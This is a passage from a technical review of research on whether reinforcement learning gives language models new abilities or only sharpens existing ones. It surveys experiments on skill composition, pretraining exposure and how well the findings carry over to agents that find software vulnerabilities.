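RL might have restored an old ability in Llama instead of building a new one. Llama had almost certainly seen many nested function calls in its pretraining code, and fine-tuning on over 100,000 single-function examples may have trained it to look at only one function at a time. The comparison at 1,024 attempts does not settle this, because its baseline is the fine-tuned model, not the original Llama. Testing the original model on nested functions with their definitions visible would help separate the two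 explanations.

The researchers also tested whether the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. None of the models had RL on Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks through fine-tuning solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Further RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model whose RL included pairs solved about 6% and the others almost none.

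A model that had practised combining string functions but had no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely at Countdown. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model must already have the basic skills a task requires before a general skill of combining them can help. This result may overstate the importance of those basic skills, since a model of this size can add and subtract without special training. The model may instead have forgotten how to approach such puzzles, or never learned the expected answer format.

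### Why other experiments found no such gain

In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, yet the models rarely solved problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, but that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Both results fit those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model failed to combine functions after RL on single functions.

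*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with them. Its model could already solve individual algebra problems, and RL then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five. RL substantially improved performance on these chains if the earlier fine-tuning data had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if the data had included no chains. *Select and Improve* describes this as "in tension" with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

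*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four string functions. Models that went straight to RL stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the training budget. Other models first had supervised training on combined examples, which produced most of their improvement. They reached 40% to 48% after that stage, depending on the set of functions, and 50% to 61% after RL.

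A likely reason for the disagreement is that the experiments started RL on chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the shortest possible combination. Suppose a model links one function to the next correctly 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It then solves one pair in ten, and a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success about 81% of the time. A chain of four functions needs three correct links, so the model solves one in a thousand, and only 1.6% of groups contain a success. The same algorithm could therefore teach a model to combine functions in one experiment and appear unable to in another.

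The skill also depends on the structure of the problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the expressions that models wrote for Countdown. After RL, the models could handle new arrangements of operations and more numbers than they had practised with. They learned expressions that split the operations evenly, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)). A model that has learned to combine parts in one arrangement may therefore fail when a problem arranges the same parts differently.

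### From no successes to a solved family

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested problems that a model could not solve at all. Its benchmark, DELTA, generates families of programming problems from templates. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on what it finds, or add a colour to the end. In the HAS family, the program must accept tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours.

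Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress either. The researchers then gave each program partial credit for the share of several test tapes that it handled correctly. Failed programs now earned different rewards, so the model had something to learn from. But this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.

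At that point, Sun and colleagues switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved every test problem. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement long after training seems to have stalled.

The model may have been learning during the long plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At one success in 10,000 rollouts, the model would succeed about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success in a group, so even these few successes could gradually have made others more likely.

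Sun and colleagues also replaced partial credit with practice on related problems. After training on basic families, the model practised on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice on the family that required recognising patterns in the tape, as HAS does, led to near-complete mastery of HAS. Practice on the other family, which treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers, left the model with a low success rate on HAS. This suggests that easier tasks have to share a hard task's structure to prepare a model for it.

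Partial credit did not always work. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the partial score rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Rewarding partial success can lead a model to programs that pass many test cases without bringing it closer to the approach that would pass them all.

For HAS, RL clearly produced a procedure that the model could not practically reach before training. But the prompt explained the whole language, including every operation and a worked example. The logic of these puzzles also resembles that of finite-state automata, simple abstract machines covered in computer science textbooks. The model had to work out how to combine an unusual set of parts into a pattern detector, rather than learn a missing fact.

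To test how far such learning transfers, the researchers trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. Each training problem had one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. After RL, the model passed 70% to 85% of new problems at the training difficulty, but less than 10% at the hard level. On some problems that joined two complications it had practised separately, its pass rate rose from near zero to 60% or 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills worked better here than in *OMEGA* because a programmer can often merge two pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

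The model still failed almost completely on special cases in which the ball repeats its path exactly. Sun and colleagues say this is because these cases need a different kind of solution. A fully accurate simulator would handle them too, so the model had probably learned programs that were good enough for ordinary motion but not exact.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

ProRL, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), runs RL for much longer than usual. It penalizes the model for departing from a reference copy, and periodically resets that copy to a more recent version of the model so that training can continue. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles built from letters.

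The puzzle gains are compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that a ProRL model lost more questions than it gained, because a model can improve on a few kinds of puzzle while losing solutions elsewhere. Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi co-authored both papers, so the less favourable count does not come only from outside critics. The trained model could have made the puzzle gains, and solved the questions that only it solved, by combining what it already knew, so neither result shows that it learned a new primitive.

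Long training depends on the model continuing to try unusual approaches. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO gradually suppressed words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Protecting these words kept one run stable for about 3,000 steps, and the method scored 2.66 percentage points higher than earlier methods on five mathematics benchmarks. This makes long runs more practical, but it is not evidence of new knowledge, because the protected words were already common in the base models.

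Cai and colleagues, who supplemented RL with a teacher's solutions, also tracked individual test problems. Their five base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these. Their totals imply that the trained models failed only 38 problems that the base models had solved, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains.

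These counts are approximate at best. Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the benchmark percentages they report imply only 53. Some starting scores also look too low. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained specifically for reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. If an unsuitable prompt or a limit on answer length held the base models back, they might have found some of the "new" solutions under better conditions.

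In one case, ordinary RL without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the AIME 2025 problems from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% that the teacher-assisted method reached. This is evidence against the claim that RL never extends the range of problems a model can solve, although the low starting score is again a reason for caution. In the teacher-assisted runs, any primitive that the models lacked could have come from the teacher's solutions, so those gains do not show that a model can acquire a primitive through reward alone.

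### Practising on invented people

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a model to link several facts. One of their training sets described small worlds of invented people, with questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt included an article about each of the 25 people in that world, so the model had to find and connect the facts but did not have to remember any.

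The researchers trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 10,000 questions from each training set, and tested them on five benchmarks. Most benchmark questions were about real people, places and events, and the prompts again supplied the evidence, mixed with irrelevant paragraphs. After training on the invented people, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 score by 56% to 131%. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. These gains are relative, so a 131% gain could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.46.

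Training on arithmetic stories and logic puzzles also improved results on the real questions, which suggests that the models learned something more general than how to follow family relationships. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions improved performance on the invented worlds but not on the real benchmarks. RL on real questions still worked better than RL on invented ones.

The training contained no real-world facts, so it cannot have taught the models the facts they needed for the real questions. It either taught them a better way to connect facts or made them use an existing way more reliably. F1 scores cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show whether the original models would have connected the same facts in hundreds of attempts. The result suggests that a security agent could practise tracing permissions through invented programs and then trace them through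 real ones, if the real code or documentation contained the facts it needed.

### Whether any model acquired a missing fact

In the four experiments with detailed results, the primitives could have come from somewhere other than the reward.

| Experiment | Available source of the primitives | What training improved |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Fine-tuning on each function | Applying functions in sequence |
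| Sun and colleagues, HAS puzzles | Pretraining and rules in the prompt | Building a pattern detector |
| Cai and colleagues | Pretraining and a teacher's solutions | Solving harder mathematics problems |
| Kabra and colleagues | Pretraining and evidence in the prompt | Connecting several facts |

The first two are good evidence for combination, while the other two are compatible with it but do not rule out sharpening. None of the four shows that reward alone taught a model a missing fact or concept. Yuan and colleagues say they have not shown that prior knowledge of the primitives is strictly necessary, and they leave open whether RL could teach both the primitives and their combination without supervised help. They expect random exploration to be an inefficient way to discover complex primitives.

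Their task also suggests how RL could teach a missing fact in principle. Suppose the researchers had never taught the model what func_16 does, and the model guessed at random among 25 familiar operations. It would guess right in 4% of attempts, so if it always applied the right operation correctly, a group of 16 rollouts would contain a success about 48% of the time. RL could reinforce the right guess until the model reliably associated func_16 with that operation. A separate question about func_16 could then confirm that the model had learned something absent from its pretraining.

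This works only because there are few possibilities and the model can already imagine each of them. Some security facts meet both conditions. For example, a web framework either checks permissions by default or it does not, and an agent could learn which from the results of its attempts. It could not learn an arbitrary 128-bit value this way, because there are far too many possibilities to guess. An agent without the concept of an object reference would fail for a different reason. It would not think to try another user's message, so there would be no such attempt to reward.

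### Game-playing systems that started without human examples

RL has taught systems new primitives before. In a blog post about their experiments, Yuan and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch and beat human experts. It knew the rules but had no human games to imitate, so it learned which moves and positions were strong by playing against itself. This is acquisition in the strict sense. Learning from rewards can therefore produce new primitives, but security agents share only some of the favourable conditions that AlphaZero had.

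Pretraining makes a security agent's search manageable by steering it toward sensible commands, but it also makes the agent less likely to try approaches unlike those in its training data. Without pretraining, an agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would face 10^50 possible sequences of just ten tokens, almost all of them nonsense. In Go, a player has at most 362 options on each turn, so even a program that chooses legal moves at random will eventually finish a game and get a result to learn from.

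Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent at its own level. When two equally weak players compete, one usually wins, so even the earliest games produce useful rewards. A novice security agent facing an ordinary program may fail every time and earn no reward. Developers could train an attacking agent against a defending one, but the contest is less balanced than Go. For example, the defender could win by disabling the program's features, which would teach neither agent much about the flaw.

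An agent can fail at security tasks in a sandbox as often as necessary without harming anyone. But each attempt may require starting a container, running software and waiting for the results, which takes much longer than placing a stone on a simulated Go board. The rules of Go also determine who has won, whereas the designer of a grader for missing authorization checks must specify who may read what.

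## The view that it depends on what the base model already has

According to this view, the two camps describe models in different starting states. If the base model can already find a solution, RL makes that solution more frequent. If the model has all the parts of a solution but rarely puts them together, RL can combine them into a new procedure. If a part is missing, RL achieves little or nothing. Whether RL can teach a vulnerability class would then depend on the model and the class, and researchers could find out by testing the model before training it.

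Testing this view requires knowing what the base model learned before reinforcement learning, so several groups have trained small models on data they wrote or selected themselves.

### Practice at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic problems. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k experiments.) For each problem, a program generated a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and turned it into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. The number of operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the final number and every required step were right, so a lucky guess was unlikely to count.

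In the first experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one difficulty range at a time.

On the familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the model had practised. This is what the sharpening view predicts. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, on problems outside the pretraining range. These included problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly solve and RL had not covered. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little because almost every attempt failed.

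Zhang and colleagues call the productive range of task difficulty the model's "edge of competence". They recommend training on tasks that the model fails at first but can solve given many attempts. They also recommend retesting the model regularly, because it can solve harder tasks as it improves.

They argue that this reconciles the two camps, since critics of RL tested subjects that pretraining had covered well, while supporters tested unfamiliar tasks. But this doesn't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues. The base model could solve many of their test problems only with repeated attempts, which puts those problems at the edge of competence by this definition, yet pass@256 still fell. The type of problem may also matter, because a harder competition problem may need a different idea, while a longer arithmetic story needs more of the same steps.

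### How little exposure is too little

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues made one kind of story rare in pretraining. The models learned from zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only two. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. Every model was then trained with the same RL, on about 200,000 samples split equally between zoo and school problems of all difficulties.

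The models could learn the arithmetic from the zoo problems. The school problems presumably added the vocabulary and unstated rules of school stories, such as the rule that a city's total number of schools includes its medical schools. The closest parallel in security is a model that knows how to review code but has read very little about one vulnerability class.

With 0% or 0.1% exposure to school problems in pretraining, RL failed to teach the models to solve them. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the models had seen only two-operation school problems in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL needs a "seed" from pretraining and advise developers to cover basic knowledge of each domain at a density of about 1%.

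The 1% threshold is less certain than this advice suggests. The researchers tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. It also applies to only one model size and one amount of RL.

Another experiment shows that the kind of exposure also matters. When the rare school problems covered all difficulties instead of only the simplest, 0.1% exposure was enough for the model to improve on school problems even if RL used only zoo problems. A similar amount of very simple material had not been enough. In security, an official definition of a vulnerability class is more like the simple material, and a detailed account of how someone found such a flaw is more like the varied worked examples.

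The mixture of problems in RL also mattered. A model with 1% exposure to simple school problems improved little on them when they made up 1% or less of its RL training. When they made up 10%, its pass@128 on them rose by more than 76 percentage points. A developer who wants to teach a rare vulnerability class therefore also has to include enough of it in the RL tasks.

### A share of the corpus or a number of examples

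If the 1% refers to tokens, the successful model saw 100 million tokens of school problems. If it refers to problems, the model saw fewer tokens, because two-operation problems are shorter than average. In a 15-trillion-token corpus, 1% would be 150 billion tokens, more than the 100 billion that Olmo 3 used for its whole mid-training stage. No single vulnerability class is likely to make up that much text. If RL required a class to make up 1% of the corpus, it could hardly teach a model even the most common classes.

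If the absolute number of tokens matters instead, a well-documented class might reach 100 million, which is less than 0.001% of that corpus. We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' experiment which matters, because all their corpora were the same size, so the share and the number rose together. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the 100 million tokens of school problems and making the rest of the corpus ten times larger.

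The number of examples might be what counts, because every example changes the model's weights and a larger model has more room to store rare information. But their share of the corpus might matter too, since training on the rest changes the same weights and can overwrite what the model learned from the rare examples.

"Share" can also mean two things, and Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. For a lock that rarely changes, the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch.

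The researchers varied how often each pairing of obstacle and tool appeared in the corpus, and how often the players switched in time. Pairings that appeared in as few as 900 games, or 0.01% of the corpus, caught up during RL. But when players switched in at most one in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 RL runs learned to switch. When players switched in one in 23, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to.

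The most important factor was therefore the share of these situations in which the corpus showed the right response, not how common the situations were. The habit of switching that the models had learned from other games probably helped them with the rare pairings. For missing authorization checks, the equivalent measure would be how often reviewers in the training text noticed the problem when they discussed code that had it. A vulnerability class could be rare in the corpus and still have a high rate.

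Even one in 232 was not a fixed limit. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the model's behaviour before RL to calculate the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups of rollouts in which at least one rollout switched to the right tool and won.

| Expected successful groups over the run | Share of runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| about 10 | one in ten |
| about 35 | half |
| about 80 | nine in ten |

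With four or eight times as much RL, the failing models learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs, almost exactly as the count predicted. Dividing the same number of attempts into larger groups made a run less likely to succeed, because a second successful attempt in a group adds little. Nine out of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten did with groups of 256.

In the earlier example of a solution that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 1.6 million rollouts would produce about 16 successful groups. By this count, the run would have less than an even chance of learning the solution. Reaching 35 groups would take about 3.5 million rollouts, or about 35 billion for a solution that succeeds once in a billion attempts. These figures are only illustrations, because the required number of groups changed with the learning rate, optimizer and model size.

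The starting success rate that RL needs varies between experiments. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially succeeded in about 3.5% of attempts made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the task. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Because the models also differed in size, the comparison doesn't show what starting rate is needed.

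Clay and colleagues also argue that the limit applies only when the reward is all or nothing. They report that RL can teach a behaviour with negligible starting probability if the reward increases as the model gets closer to it. In their quotation task, the reward depended on how many edits separated each attempt from the target, so the grader contained the information the model lacked.

### Two measurements of a base model

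In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu of the University of Oxford proposes two measurements to make before RL. The first is support for complete solutions. The second is primitive coverage, which is whether the model can carry out each part of a solution separately. Together, the two measurements define three regimes.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Primitives | Expected effect of ordinary RL | Other training that may help |
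|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Present | Large gains at pass@1, smaller ones at large k | Usually none needed |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Present | Gains at both if some attempts succeed, otherwise none | Combined examples, easier tasks or partial credit |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one weak or missing | Little or none | Mid-training or demonstrations |

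A model could also solve the whole task but fail the tests of its parts. Qu treats this as a sign of a measurement problem. The model may have memorised the answer, used a shortcut or solved the task using different parts, or the tests may be badly designed.

To apply the framework, researchers first collect correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and break each one into primitives. They sample the base model many times on each problem and calculate pass@k for the largest k their compute budget allows. They also read some of the successful attempts to see how many were lucky guesses.

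Next, they test each primitive separately. They give the model any intermediate result it needs and tell it which operation to perform, so that it does not have to plan. If q_j is the success rate for primitive j, then

coverage = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, q_m.

Coverage is the smallest success rate, so rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 give a coverage of 0.20. The average of 0.68 would hide the weak primitive. But one badly worded test can make coverage look low, so Qu recommends reporting the other success rates as well.

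The "handoff curve" shows where a model gets stuck. Researchers give it the first t steps of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest, H(t). The composition gap is

G(t) = H(t) − H(0).

Suppose a model never finds the flaw in the program that passes a message number to a background job. If it succeeds in 70% of attempts once someone points out the connection between the page and the job, the gap is 0.7. The model can do the later steps, so it probably fails because it doesn't make the connection on its own.

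Researchers must classify the task before they see the RL results. Otherwise they could explain any failure by saying that a primitive was missing, and no experiment could count against the framework. The boundaries between the regimes depend on the algorithm, the grader and the number of attempts, and Qu does not offer a general rule for setting them.

### What happened when a primitive was missing

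Qu tested the framework with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 41872 gives 18724, and applying G to that gives 48724. Each problem used two to four operations, including both F and G, and the grader checked every step.

Qu used supervised training to give three models, each with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, different starting points for RL. Some versions learned only F, while others learned both F and G. Some also received 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. Every version then went through the same RL in three separate runs. The table shows pass@1 on 150 test problems before RL and the average across the three runs after it.

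| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

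As the framework predicts, models that had learned only F stayed at zero. But RL also failed to teach the combination to two of the three models that had learned both operations. They stayed at zero too, although they performed each operation almost perfectly on its own.

Gemma was the exception. It had solved none of the test problems before RL, but the training logs showed that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which means at least six successes in 128,000 attempts. If there were exactly six, a model with the same success rate on the test problems would have about a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts. Gemma's score of zero on the test problems therefore did not mean that it was unable to produce combined solutions.

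Rare successes are a plausible explanation for Gemma's improvement, but Qu looked for them only after seeing the result. Qu also reports the count only for Gemma, so the two Qwen models may have had rare successes too. Averaging over three runs could also hide large differences between runs, like those Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found.

The models that learned F and then saw 300 examples combining F and G had never practised G alone. They succeeded in at most 0.5% of attempts before RL and in 17% to 40% afterwards. The combined examples showed G in use, so the models learned G from supervised training, and RL made the resulting solutions more frequent. These results are not evidence that reward alone can teach a missing operation.

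Before RL, these models still failed almost every question that tested G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly in a complete solution. Testing primitives separately can therefore miss a skill that a model has learned only in context. A security agent might likewise find a flaw in a program but fail a direct question about the concept behind it.

Models did much better when they were taught G separately before the 300 combined examples. But the separate teaching also gave them many more successes before RL, so support alone could explain the difference. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether measuring primitives improves on predictions based on support alone.

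### Two skills learned separately

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that primitives matter beyond their effect on the initial success rate. The researchers created biographies of fictional people and taught models two skills: recalling facts from training and using new facts in the prompt. Combined questions required both skills. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to remember who the editor's business partner was.

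The researchers gave versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model different supervised training, then the same RL on 12,800 questions that combined two skills. RL roughly doubled the accuracy of the version that had already learned both skills separately. On the hardest questions, which involved relationships that no training question had used, that version improved from 24% to 51%. Versions that had learned only one skill did not generalise well after RL.

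Other versions were trained on a small set of combined questions instead of on the two skills. They started RL with similar accuracy to the version that had learned both skills, but gained almost nothing. Starting accuracy therefore did not determine what RL could achieve. However, this was accuracy on the first attempt, so the versions may still have differed in what they could solve given hundreds of attempts.

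This study produced both camps' results. After separate training in the two skills, the model with RL stayed ahead of the model without it up to 512 attempts, but after supervised training on combined questions, the lead disappeared by about 32 attempts.

The first of these results does not fit neatly into Qu's regimes. The model had both skills and answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly before RL, which suggests amplification. However, that regime predicts that the model's lead would shrink, and it did not. The average could combine questions the model solved easily with others it never solved, so the framework is better suited to individual tasks than to whole benchmarks.

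Cheng and colleagues also examined questions the model got wrong both before and after RL. Before RL, 86% of the first errors involved facts in the prompt, and they usually came early in the answer. After RL, 70% involved facts the model should have remembered, and they usually came near the end. RL seems to have improved how the model connected the facts, which left recall as the main weakness.

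The paper's title calls separate skills a prerequisite, but supervised training on a mixture of both skills and combined questions worked nearly as well without RL. It scored 43% on the hardest questions and 80% on familiar types, where RL scored 73%. With Llama-3.2-1B, teaching the skills separately before RL gave better results on the hardest questions than starting with combined questions, but worse results on the others.

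### Reinforcement learning on partly pretrained models

If the starting state matters, RL should affect the same model differently at different points in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and running RL on copies saved along the way.

RL raised a model's pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Some RL runs that started from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores come from the runs that did improve. One would expect such uneven results if the early checkpoints were close to the minimum that RL needs.

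Four billion tokens is very little for a language model, but this corpus was unusually rich in mathematics. If the mathematical data, 20% of the corpus, was spread evenly, the earliest successful copy had trained on about 800 million tokens of it. The result therefore shows that RL can work early in pretraining, but it provides little evidence about subjects the model has barely seen.

On MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems, RL helped the original model less. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning data to pretraining made the gains from RL much larger. Using a larger model instead, with 4 billion parameters, raised scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL. More rollouts per problem did not change the final result, so in this setting they did not make up for weaker pretraining.

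Bansal and colleagues also found that the training just before RL affected whether RL narrowed the model's range. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they ran RL directly on the pretrained model, both rose. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the sharpening that other researchers observed. Cheng and colleagues' result after fine-tuning on combined questions supports the same conclusion.

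But 32 attempts may be too few to support that conclusion, because a base model that is behind at 32 may catch up with more attempts, as base models often did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The reward also included credit for correct format, which could account for part of the gain.

### What mid-training can add

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. RL generates each rollout token, runs it through a reference copy of the model and uses it to update the weights. They estimate that this takes about 5/3 as much computation as training on one token of ordinary text. An RL run with 102,400 samples, six rollouts per sample and 2,048 tokens per rollout therefore takes about as much computation as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

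The mid-training data consisted mostly of worked problems with 11 to 14 operations, and RL used problems of the same kinds. Pass@1 on these problems was highest when the researchers spent 80% of the compute on mid-training and 20% on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of the compute on RL after a short period of mid-training worked better. Combining mid-training and RL improved results on these harder problems by 10.8% over RL alone.

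But when the researchers increased the budget to the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone achieved the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training may help mainly by making the first successes more common, which matters less when a developer can run many more attempts.

In this experiment, the models had already learned the necessary arithmetic in pretraining, so mid-training improved their support without adding any new operation. Mid-training could supply a missing primitive only if its data contained that primitive, as Qu's combined examples contained G.

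Developers can also give a vulnerability class a substantial share of mid-training much more easily than of pretraining. One percent of Olmo 3's mid-training data is 1 billion tokens, while 1% of its pretraining data is up to 59 billion. Developers can produce more text from scarce material by having another model rewrite it, as Ovadia and colleagues did with security records. But many versions of the same definition might be no more useful than the two-operation school problems were at 0.1%.

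### From small models to security agents

None of these experiments involved security, and most used models with no more than 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues' models also had a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens and were trained only on arithmetic stories. A large general model might need far fewer examples of a rare vulnerability class because what it learned about related flaws could carry over. It might instead need more if a much larger body of conflicting or irrelevant text makes the right response less likely.

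The experiments also depended on primitives that the researchers could identify in advance. Qu's problems had two primitives, and the grader could check every step. For a missing authorization check, one expert might treat "knowing who may read this message" as a single primitive, while another might split it into the user's identity, the message's owner and the access rule. Because coverage depends on the weakest primitive, the two experts could place the same model in different regimes. For a little-known vulnerability class, they might also omit a necessary primitive because nobody has recognised its importance yet.

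## Whether the training environment can supply the missing knowledge

An agent working in a harness opens source files and documentation, runs commands, and reads error messages and program output. If any of this text explains a vulnerability class that pretraining left out, the missing knowledge is in the agent's context before the grader runs. The sharpening argument leaves out this text. In that argument, the reward is the only source of new information, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit.

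Such text can help a great deal. CyberFactory reported its gains on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce known flaws in open-source projects. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a single attempt at each of 200 CyberGym tasks. It solved 23.5% of them with the code and a short description of the flaw, and 60% when it also had the crash output, the patch and the corrected source.

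The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the context and would disappear without it. An agent keeps what it reads only if training moves the content into the weights or the developer stores it somewhere else.

### One training episode with a note

Suppose a model that lacks the concept of an object reference gets the bulletin board program that shows any message to any member, but this time the container also holds a file of developer notes. One paragraph in the notes explains that the message number in a request comes from the user, who can change it, so the program must check whose message it is.

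In one rollout, the agent opens the notes. The harness adds their text to the context, where it influences every later token the model writes. The agent looks for the check that the notes describe, finds none, and reports the flaw. The grader confirms the report and returns a reward of 1. Most other rollouts in the group never opened the notes and failed, so this rollout gets a large positive advantage.

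The training code then runs the whole transcript through the model, but it usually applies the loss only to tokens that the agent wrote. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe this as standard practice when developers train terminal agents with GRPO. Terminal output can inform later commands, but the model is never trained to produce it. For each token the agent wrote, the update is roughly

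advantage × ∇ log π(token | task, notes, earlier steps).

The notes are part of the condition, to the right of the bar, so the update makes the agent's successful actions more probable when the notes are present. It also makes opening the notes more probable, because that was one of the agent's own actions. But the update doesn't directly train the model to take the same actions without the notes, so the model may learn to use notes without storing what they contain.

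The size of the update also suggests that a model learns little about when to write a word it can copy from its context. With softmax, the update to a chosen token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the decisive word in the agent's reasoning is "owner", and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 with the notes in view, the update is 0.05 times the advantage. Without the notes, the probability might be 0.001 and the update 0.999 times the advantage, about 20 times as large.

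Some of the content may still be stored in the weights. The agent might restate the explanation in its own words, which do count as training targets, and the model uses the same weights whether or not the notes are present. The argument therefore implies that storage would be weak rather than absent.

A developer can store the content more directly by letting the model use the notes to generate a successful transcript, then removing them before training on it. The developer also deletes the step that opened the notes and any mention of them. The model now has to assign a high probability to checking the message's owner with nothing in the context to copy from, so the information has to come from the weights. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues and cites three later papers that used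 it to compress factual information into weights.

The knowledge in this case comes from whoever wrote the notes, and the reward only helps choose which transcripts to keep. The method can also teach the model the wrong lesson. For example, if the notes name a file that exists in only one project, the model may learn to guess that file name in every project.

### Removing the note

To find out what training stored, researchers need to test the model with and without the note, both before and after training. The figures below are invented to show how two training methods could look equally good with the note but differ without it.

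| Test condition | Before training | After ordinary RL with the notes | After training with the notes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes available | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Notes removed | 2% | 4% | 45% |

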